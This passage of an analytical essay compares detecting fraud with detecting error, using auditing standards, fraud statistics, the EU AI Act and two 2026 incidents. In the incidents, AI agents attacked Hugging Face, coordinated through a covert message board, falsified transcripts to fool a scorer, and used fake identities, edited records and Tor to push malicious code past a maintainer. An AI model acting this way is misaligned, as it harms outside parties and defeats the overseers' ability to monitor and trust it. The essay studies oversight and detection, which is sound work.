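The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but when faults are rare, there are many more sound items for them to flag by mistake. In the bottom row, only about one flag in 334 is right, though a manager who has read that warned experts are 75% accurate might expect three in four.

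A stricter criterion would not solve this problem. With the same d′ of 1.35, reviewers who cut their false-alarm rate from 25% to 0.1% would catch only about 4 of the 100 faults and raise about 100 false alarms, so 96% of their flags would still be wrong. For half of the flags to be right while the hit rate stays at 75%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.075%, which requires a d′ of about 3.85. Raising d′ that much would probably require better evidence, such as a test that reliably separates sound code from sabotaged code.

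Flags that are nearly always wrong can still be useful. An item picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and a flag triples that chance. If a computer can check each flag in a second, the organisation can easily check all 25,050 and find three-quarters of the faults. If an engineer needs an hour for each, checking them all will take more than twelve years of full-time work. The usefulness of a warned reviewer then depends less on the warning than on how long the next check takes.

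### How long would the warning work?

One of these reviewers, handling 100 items a day, would raise about 25 false alarms a day and catch a real fault about once every 13 working days. That is more than 300 false alarms between catches. Her daily experience would suggest that the original warning was mistaken, even if it was entirely justified.

The experiments on warnings don't show how reviewers behave months after a warning, when they have found nothing, which is what a bank or hospital would want to know. In Braz and colleagues' study, developers reviewed one piece of code right after the instruction. In the X-ray study, half the images were fake, so the radiologists' suspicion kept proving correct.

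The low-prevalence effect and the ignored error messages of the Therac-25 both suggest that the warning's influence would fade. Neither the participants in the search experiments nor the Therac-25 operators had been warned of deliberate deception, and reviewers might remember such a warning for longer than a routine alarm. But they would still find, as those two groups did, that their suspicions were wrong nearly every time.

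The effect could fade because the reviewer keeps reading every item but stops reporting minor oddities, which would mean her criterion has moved back. It could also fade because she stops reading closely, which would mean *a* has fallen. Repeating the warning or using bursts of common targets, as Wolfe and colleagues did, might help in either case.

A gradual decline in the examination rate would be enough to undo a reversal of the ranking. In the earlier invented example, a warning raised the examination rate to 90%, and an examination revealed 30% of concealed faults. If the examination rate then falls by a tenth of its value every month, it will be 59% after four months. Reviewers will then catch just under 18% of concealed faults, slightly below the share of honest errors that the tired reviewers caught before the warning. Auditors, who are supposed to bring professional skepticism to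 every set of accounts, therefore don't rely on warnings alone and also follow procedures that are required whether or not they suspect anything.

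## How do auditors and the law separate fraud from error?

Financial auditing rules distinguish fraud from error. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an independent auditor examines them for material misstatements, meaning ones important enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. Managers and staff make honest mistakes, and a few steal or lie. The auditor has to look for both error and fraud in the same accounts by the same deadline.

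The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets auditing rules for more than 130 jurisdictions. It revised its rules on fraud after several corporate failures drew public attention to auditors, according to its fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. The new rules, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240, apply to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose year starts in January, they first apply to the 2027 accounts.

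Under ISA 240, a misstatement is fraud if the action behind it was intentional and error if it was not. This distinction is close to the one between deliberate concealment and honest error, but not identical, because people can commit fraud without hiding it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people who abused their jobs to enrich themselves, and 11% of them involved no concealment. The most common concealment method was creating false paper documents, which happened in 39% of all cases.

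### Harder to find, but by which procedure?

The IAASB says that an auditor is more likely to miss a material misstatement that results from fraud than one that results from error. This looks like the premise of the a fortiori argument, that both failures lie on one scale and fraud is harder to detect. But the IAASB also says that procedures that are effective for detecting error may not be effective for detecting fraud. If so, an auditor can't deal with fraud just by doing more of what works against error.

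An invented example shows how both can be true. One clerk mistakenly records some invoices at the wrong amount. Another records payments the company never owed and forges an invoice to match each one. The auditor can compare each entry with its invoice, ask the supplier to confirm the amount, or inspect the invoice for signs of forgery. Suppose comparing entries with invoices reveals 95% of the mistakes it is applied to but only 2% of the forgeries, asking the supplier reveals 90% of both, and inspecting the invoice reveals 30% of the forgeries and none of the mistakes.

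| Procedure | Entries examined | Mistakes caught | Forgeries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare entry with invoice | 20% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Compare entry with invoice | 40% | 38% | 0.8% |
| Ask the supplier | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Inspect the invoice for forgery | 20% | 0% | 6% |

An auditor who only compares entries with invoices will find forgeries much harder to catch than mistakes, as expected from the first statement. Doubling the work of comparing them catches many more mistakes but almost no more forgeries, as expected from the second. But if the auditor asks suppliers, the two are equally easy to catch. If the auditor physically inspects the invoices, forgeries are easier to catch, because a mistake leaves no forged invoice to find.

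The ranking therefore depends on the procedure. "Fraud is harder to find than error" is a reasonable summary of ordinary audits, in which most evidence comes from the company itself. The IAASB supports this claim by explaining how people conceal fraud, for instance by forging documents, leaving transactions out of the records or lying to the auditor. It gives no detection rates for fraud or error, so its ranking is a professional judgement.

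### What the chance of detection depends on

According to the IAASB, an auditor's ability to detect a fraud depends on the perpetrator's skill, the frequency and extent of the manipulation, the degree of collusion, the relative size of the individual amounts manipulated, and the seniority of the people involved.

Honest errors are also easier to find when they are large or frequent. A mistake that recurs every month, or that adds a zero to a large payment, is easier to find than a small one that happens once. But a thief can choose the size and frequency of the thefts. Suppose an auditor examines every payment above £10,000 and a random 60 of the 10,000 smaller ones. The auditor is certain to examine a single stolen payment of £50,000. If the thief takes the same sum in 100 payments of £500, the sample has only a 45% chance of including any of them.

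Skill and collusion have no real counterpart in honest error, since nobody is trying to hide the mistake. Collusion can defeat a procedure that otherwise works well. In the invoice example, a supplier who shares the stolen money will confirm the forged invoice, and the auditor will treat the confirmation as independent evidence. The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence seem persuasive.

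The IAASB considers management fraud harder to detect than employee fraud because managers can often alter records or override the controls that would stop an ordinary employee. The AI agent that wrote the engineer's login system had a similar advantage, because it also wrote the tests meant to show that the system worked.

ACFE reports how long frauds lasted before somebody detected them, which gives a rough check on two of these factors.

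| Perpetrator | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 |
| One person | 12 months | $55,000 |
| Two people | 12 months | $125,000 |
| Three or more people | 12 months | $324,000 |

The durations fit the IAASB's view of seniority, although senior people may also commit different kinds of fraud. Financial statement frauds lasted a median of 24 months, twice as long as frauds in general. Frauds involving collusion caused larger losses but didn't last longer. This is weak evidence against the IAASB's view of collusion, because any frauds that collusion hid permanently would be missing from the table.

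### When the fault is visible but the motive is not

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. Suppose customers owe a company £10 million, and its managers expect 2% of this to go unpaid. If 5% goes unpaid, the accounts overstated what customers would pay by £300,000. The managers may have made an honest misjudgement, or they may have picked a low figure to make the year look better.

The IAASB concedes that in areas requiring judgement, such as estimates, auditors find it difficult to determine whether fraud or error caused a misstatement. The difficulty is mainly in establishing intention, which the auditor can't see. The auditor can see that 2% was too low, but it was equally too low under either explanation.

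ISA 240 requires auditors to compare earlier estimates with what happened. A run of bad estimates may reveal more about motive than a single one, which reveals little. If honest errors are equally likely to raise or lower profit, the chance that five in a row raise it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But a manager who is sincerely optimistic every year would produce the same run, so the comparison can expose a bias without showing that anyone meant to deceive. *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (IAASB staff, 2025) explains that bias becomes fraudulent when management intends to mislead.

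Auditors need to know whether a misstatement was intentional because that affects how far they can trust other evidence. If they find a misstatement due to fraud, the IAASB requires them to reconsider the reliability of management's statements and of the evidence they have already collected. Even a small fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as material because it raises doubts about the person responsible for the company's controls. An honest error of the same size might only need to be corrected.

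The same problem would arise with an AI system that deliberately did mediocre work. A reviewer might find every weakness in a set of safety tests and still not know whether the system had done its best. Like the auditor, the reviewer would have to look for a pattern across many tasks, such as tests that are weak only where a strong one would have exposed the system. Measuring how many faults reviewers catch would not show whether they can find such a pattern.

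### What auditors have to do about fraud

ISA 240 requires auditors to work with professional skepticism, which the IAASB defines as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement from error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. Before its revision, the standard told auditors to be skeptical despite their past experience of the managers' honesty. The board deleted the reference to past experience because of concerns that it might undermine skepticism, and it now expects auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". Ten years of accurate accounts can lead auditors to trust a manager too much, just as a reliable record can lead people to trust an AI system too much.

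Two of the duties are new. Auditors must remain alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and they must design their responses to fraud risks without favouring evidence that supports management or excluding evidence that contradicts it. Before they finish, they must also evaluate whether their assessment of those risks still holds.

Attitude alone may not achieve much, since experiments suggest that suspicion can increase false alarms without improving detection. ISA 240 also sets several more specific duties. One requires the audit team to discuss how managers could commit and conceal fraudulent reporting or override the company's controls, and how someone could steal its assets. That discussion is more useful than a general warning if it gives the auditors particular things to look for, as the instruction to focus on security did for the developers in the study by Braz and colleagues.

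Auditors must also include an element of unpredictability in the choice, timing and extent of their procedures. For example, they might count the stock at a warehouse without notice, or test accounts that they left alone the year before. As the earlier sampling example showed, this matters only against someone who has learned where the reviewer never looks. The requirement is modest, though, because "an element" could mean one surprise visit, and a fraudster may still be able to predict everything else.

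Auditors must perform some procedures even if they see no specific risk. The IAASB reasons that managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, so auditors must always test journal entries (the records that make up the accounts), including entries made at the end of the period. They must also obtain evidence that the list they sample from is complete, because a sample can't include an entry that someone left off the list. Reviewers of AI agents face the same limit if they sample from a log that the agent can edit.

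ISA 240 also deals with inattention. It requires the partner in charge to determine that the team has enough time and the right skills, which are the main supports of a and d in the a × d model. The IAASB also notes that managers may put undue time pressure on auditors, and gives an example where this was a possible sign that they were concealing fraud. If so, the concealer causes the inattention by leaving the reviewer too little time to look.

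These rules show that the profession has not treated fraud as a harder kind of error that calls only for more care. If it had, requiring auditors to be unpredictable would make little sense. The rules only set out what auditors must do, so they are not evidence that auditors who follow them catch more fraud.

### How frauds come to light

Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's cases, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 2%.

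These figures are shares of the frauds that somebody detected, so the 2% for external auditors is not their detection rate, which is the share of the frauds they examined that they recognised. Suppose 1,000 frauds take place and 500 are never detected. Of the other 500, tips reveal 215 (43%), external auditors find 10 (2%), and other methods reveal the rest. If the auditors examined the records of 40 of the 1,000 frauds, they caught 25% of those they examined. If they examined 400, they caught 2.5%, although their share of the detected frauds is 2% in both cases.

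The share for tips needs the same caution. In this example, only 21.5% of all frauds led to a tip that exposed them.

The figure for external audit may look low for other reasons too. ACFE counts only the method that detected a fraud first, so a theft that an employee reports in March is not counted as detected by audit, even if the auditor would have noticed it in December. Many of the frauds may also have been too small for the auditor to look for. The median loss was $104,000, which could be immaterial in a large company's accounts. The cases also exclude frauds that people decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

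The cases come from fraud examiners who volunteered details of investigations they had worked on, so they may not be typical even of detected frauds. They also include no honest errors, so they can't test the IAASB's claim that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error. Testing that would require comparing the two under the same audit.

The figures suggest that many frauds come to light through evidence the fraudster didn't control. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. A colleague may have seen the stolen goods leave the building, and a customer may know that an invoice is false even if it matches the books. Organisations with a formal channel for tips took a median of 11 months to detect a fraud, compared with 17 months for those without one. The channels may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that have them may also be better run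 in other ways.

An organisation that relies on AI agents can't assume it will receive such tips. An agent working alone has no colleague who might notice something odd and report it. The people who use its output may notice a fault, but only if it visibly affects them.

### The watchdog's duty

Courts had to decide how suspicious an auditor should be long before the IAASB existed. The best-known English judgment on the question came in 1896, in the second of two appeals about the auditors of a cotton mill in liquidation. The Law Reports' *In re Kingston Cotton Mill Company* records the first appeal, from November 1895, under the misfeasance of company officers.

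The mill's manager had deliberately overstated its stock of cotton and yarn for several years. This made the company look profitable, and it paid dividends it could not afford. The auditors took the stock figures from certificates the manager had signed. The Court of Appeal decided that they were not liable, because they were entitled to trust an apparently reliable manager as long as nothing aroused their suspicion. Lord Justice Lopes described an auditor as a watchdog but not a bloodhound. If something did arouse suspicion, the auditor had the heavier duty of investigating it fully.

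The manager's fraud was deliberate, but it wasn't hard to detect. The auditors could have started with the opening stock, added the year's purchases and subtracted its sales. Lord Justice Lindley accepted that the result would have called for an explanation. This calculation therefore had a high revelation rate, d, but its examination rate, a, was zero because nobody did it. Although the manager was hiding the fraud, the auditors missed it for the same reason the doctor missed the wrong dose.

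Modern auditors couldn't rely on the manager's word so freely, but part of the 1896 approach survives. Under ISA 240, auditors must investigate further if something leads them to believe a document may not be authentic. Warning signs include serial numbers out of sequence, unexpected logos, and electronic files edited after their supposed completion date. The auditor might then ask the third party named in the document to confirm it, or bring in an expert. But auditors don't have to carry out procedures specifically designed to find such signs.

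The IAASB removed a sentence from ISA 240 that allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. It said the sentence might have undermined the duty to investigate, and that the general principle remains in another standard. The default is therefore still to accept a document until something looks wrong with it.

This saves a lot of work because most documents are genuine. But a skilled forger leaves nothing to arouse suspicion, so the heavier duty never begins. A company has the same problem if its engineers study an AI agent's work in depth only after an automated check flags it. The tests of journal entries avoid this problem because auditors must do them whether or not anything looks wrong.

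Ireland may add further steps for auditors who do suspect fraud. In June 2026, its audit regulator, IAASA, published a draft standard, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 240 and Conforming Amendments and Consequential Amendments*. The draft reproduces much of the international text, but one addition covers public-interest entities, a legal category that includes listed companies and banks. An auditor with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud in such an entity's accounts would have to invite the entity to investigate, unless the law prohibits this. If the entity didn't investigate, the auditor would have to inform the authorities.

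### What the EU AI Act says about overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, addresses inattentive review. The companies that develop these systems must enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only this one.

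They also see a mismatch between the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias and where that bias occurs, which is at the organisation that uses the system and assigns people to oversee it. In the hospital example, the company that sells the letter-drafting system could warn the doctor about over-reliance while the hospital still gave her thirty letters to sign before the end of her shift. An audit partner, by contrast, has to determine that the team has enough time.

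Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a court or regulator would often need to know the right decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is difficult or even impossible to establish for many decisions. An approval that turned out badly might reflect automation bias, or it might be one that any careful person would have given on the same evidence.

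Article 14's provision on automation bias addresses a weakness in the overseer, not deception by the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. This wording could cover sabotage that left visible signs, but the article has no warning like the IAASB's that what works against error may not work against fraud. It also doesn't require unpredictable checks or evidence from outside the system's control.

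Awareness of automation bias might have led the doctor to read her letters more carefully, but it would have been little help to the engineer, who was already reading every line.

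## In known cases, was the AI's misconduct hidden or just not looked at?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during two security tests, one at OpenAI and one at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI and AISI have since published what the agents did, how long it went on before anyone stepped in, and what exposed it. Each case can therefore be compared with the doctor's wrong dose, which was in plain view, and the engineer's hidden login flaw.

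### Seventy thousand messages

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software store, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had three investigators at OpenAI for six days.

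The messages survived, as did about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' written reasoning next to their actions. The reasoning was often blunt. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it".

The agents wrote messages to each other in folder names, and one agent called the board a "covert mailbox". Folder names are an unusual place for messages, but using them counts as hiding only if the agents chose them so that reviewers would miss the messages. METR's account suggests a more practical reason, since the agents could create folders in the store and other agents could see the names. Most messages were in abbreviated but readable English.

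Almost none of these research runs were examined, because nobody at OpenAI had the job of reading them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding agents used inside the company, and much less on runs of this kind. The doctor's case differs because there was a reviewer, who didn't read the material.

One person could not have read everything. At ten seconds each, the 70,000 messages would take 194 hours to read, or about five working weeks. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If each were only one million tokens, a person reading 5,000 tokens every 15 minutes would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose analysis alone ran to well over a thousand pages.

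Discovering that the board existed would have taken much less work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, a random sample of 100 would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of the 1,200 that used the board. Software would still have had to do the first reading, since a person would need 5,000 hours to read 100 transcripts.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this judgement knowing what the agents had done, so the test favours the system. The claim is still plausible because the agents' reasoning was so open, and that openness suggests that the revelation rate, d, would have been high if anyone had looked.

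### Warnings that people did see

The message board existed before the attack. An agent left the first note on 12 May, during a training run, asking whether others had a file it needed. People at OpenAI then came across signs of trouble several times.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
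| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

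Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The 27 June case was a failure to act. The responders examined the activity and found the message board, so the review succeeded on both a and d. It failed afterwards, when staff judged that what they had found was not serious enough to stop the run.

That is closer to a strict criterion, or to what *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls a failure of interpretation, and is neither inattention nor concealment. The setting may have contributed, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like hacking. According to OpenAI, knowledge of the board and its significance also had not reached the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents by early July. The rebuild erased the old messages and closed the flaw that the agents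 had used, but they had a new board by 8 July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

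### Hiding from a scorer that did not exist

The agents did try to hide how they got their answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they found another way to produce the right answer. They wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had done this, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts.

METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in tampering. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of a command or its output. Every example METR found was a small test and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST".

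The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. The plan to fake a transcript often appeared in the same transcript as the fake, where a human reader would have seen it. METR found many passages about getting past automated security checks, but only rare and weak ones about avoiding detection by people. The clearest of these concerned people outside OpenAI. For example, one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a title that made it look like routine diagnostics. OpenAI likewise reports "little evidence" that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

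The agents' situation may explain this. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. An agent trying to get a passing score on an impossible task has a strong reason to deceive whatever awards the score, but less reason to deceive an engineer who might read the records a month later.

The finding may not be fully reliable, though, because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. When GPT-5.6 Sol described the code change disguised as diagnostics, it didn't make clear that the diagnostics label was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose. The automated search also missed some falsified records, including some by the agent that started the main July board.

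METR nevertheless considers it unlikely that agents tampered with their transcripts on a large scale and erased the evidence. It would expect to see some attempts more skilled than the crude tests but short of a perfect forgery, and it found none. This is a good argument about agents that learned by trial and error and posted their results on a shared board, but it would be much weaker for a system that already knew how to tamper, or one that worked alone and did not share its results.

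### A maintainer who said no

AISI's case includes deception aimed directly at a human reviewer. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, which had open internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. AISI's technical report, quoted in Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, says the institute had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person.

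AISI is unsure to what extent the agent believed the people were real rather than part of the test. This matters for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but either way, the maintainer faced a harmful submission presented so that they would approve it.

The maintainer refused. AISI credits human review but doesn't explain what the maintainer noticed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays more detail from Reuters. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained a program for installing malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him.

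Demir's warning is the best-documented reason for the refusal but may not be the only one. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent created a second account, posing as an independent developer, when the maintainer did not accept the code. The maintainer may already have had doubts. None of these reports includes the maintainer's own explanation.

AISI adds that a member of the public, possibly Demir, was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for handling malicious software. The agent had written the code and its description and had invented a supporter for it, but it did not control that environment. The inspection therefore provided the kind of independent evidence that the engineer lacked when he relied on tests the agent had written. The case also resembles the frauds exposed by tips, since the decisive information seems to have come from an outsider. A stranger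 could inspect this code because the project was public, whereas nobody outside the company could have inspected the engineer's login system.

AISI could also have noticed the misconduct, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the misconduct lasted up to three days. AISI's general security monitoring then detected data leaving through Tor, a network that people often use to disguise where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project.

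Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the malicious submission. Within an hour, they had stopped every run. The agent had disguised its conduct from the maintainer, but AISI had a record of it that no one had opened before the alert.

### Sorting the cases

The same act can be hidden from one reviewer and visible to another who doesn't look, so the cases have to be sorted by reviewer as well as by incident.

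| Misconduct | Reviewer | Time until discovery | What led to discovery | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, from 12 May | OpenAI | About two weeks for one team, 46 days for responders | A team's observation, then a security alert | Mostly unexamined |
| Message board, after 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Already discovered | | Examined and seen, but judged not to require a stop |
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days | An alert about other activity, then contact with the victim | Unexamined |
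| Falsified transcripts | OpenAI | Unclear | Investigation after the attack | Unclear: aimed at a scorer, with little sign of an attempt to fool people |
| Malicious code | The maintainer | Caught before approval | Probably an outsider's warning | Concealed, examined and caught |
| Malicious code | AISI | Up to 3 days | An alert about network traffic | Unexamined |

We can infer little about the cause from the delays alone, because an unread log can produce a long delay as easily as good concealment can. The message board went on for weeks although the agents discussed it openly in their reasoning, while the most deceptive submission in the table failed within days.

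In none of the table's incidents did a reviewer examine the work carefully and still miss a fault that an AI had hidden. The engineer failed in this way, and such failures are the hardest to include in a list of known incidents because a fault nobody finds can't be listed.

### Why successful concealment is missing

Like ACFE's fraud cases, the record of AI incidents includes only what somebody discovered, so it omits concealment that fully succeeded. The invented figures below show how misleading this can make the record.

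| | Open misconduct | Share discovered | Concealed misconduct | Share discovered | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment is rare | 50 | 80% | 5 | 40% | 40 open, 2 concealed |
| Concealment is common | 50 | 80% | 200 | 1% | 40 open, 2 concealed |

Concealment accounts for 9% of the misconduct in the first row and 80% in the second, yet the known cases are identical. Someone who sees only the last column can't tell which row applies. The table of real incidents also covers only known cases, so the number of "unexamined" entries in it is not evidence that AI systems rarely conceal misconduct.

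The way these incidents came to light makes the problem worse. They were discovered partly through an overloaded server, strange network traffic and a victim that noticed the break-in. An agent that quietly weakened a safety test would cause none of these. METR's transcripts have a similar bias because OpenAI chose most of them by searching for the location of the main message board. That was a sensible way to study the attack, but it would miss an agent that misbehaved without using the board.

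OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs, and AISI is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked. These reviews should find more misconduct that was visible in the records but that nobody had read. They may still miss misconduct that misleading records conceal.

The maintainer's refusal needs the same caution. It shows that a human reviewer, with help, can stop a deceptive submission from an AI agent. It doesn't show how often reviewers succeed, because a project that accepted such code without noticing would have nothing to report. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

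A catch rate needs a count of the misses, which planted faults can supply but incident reports can't.
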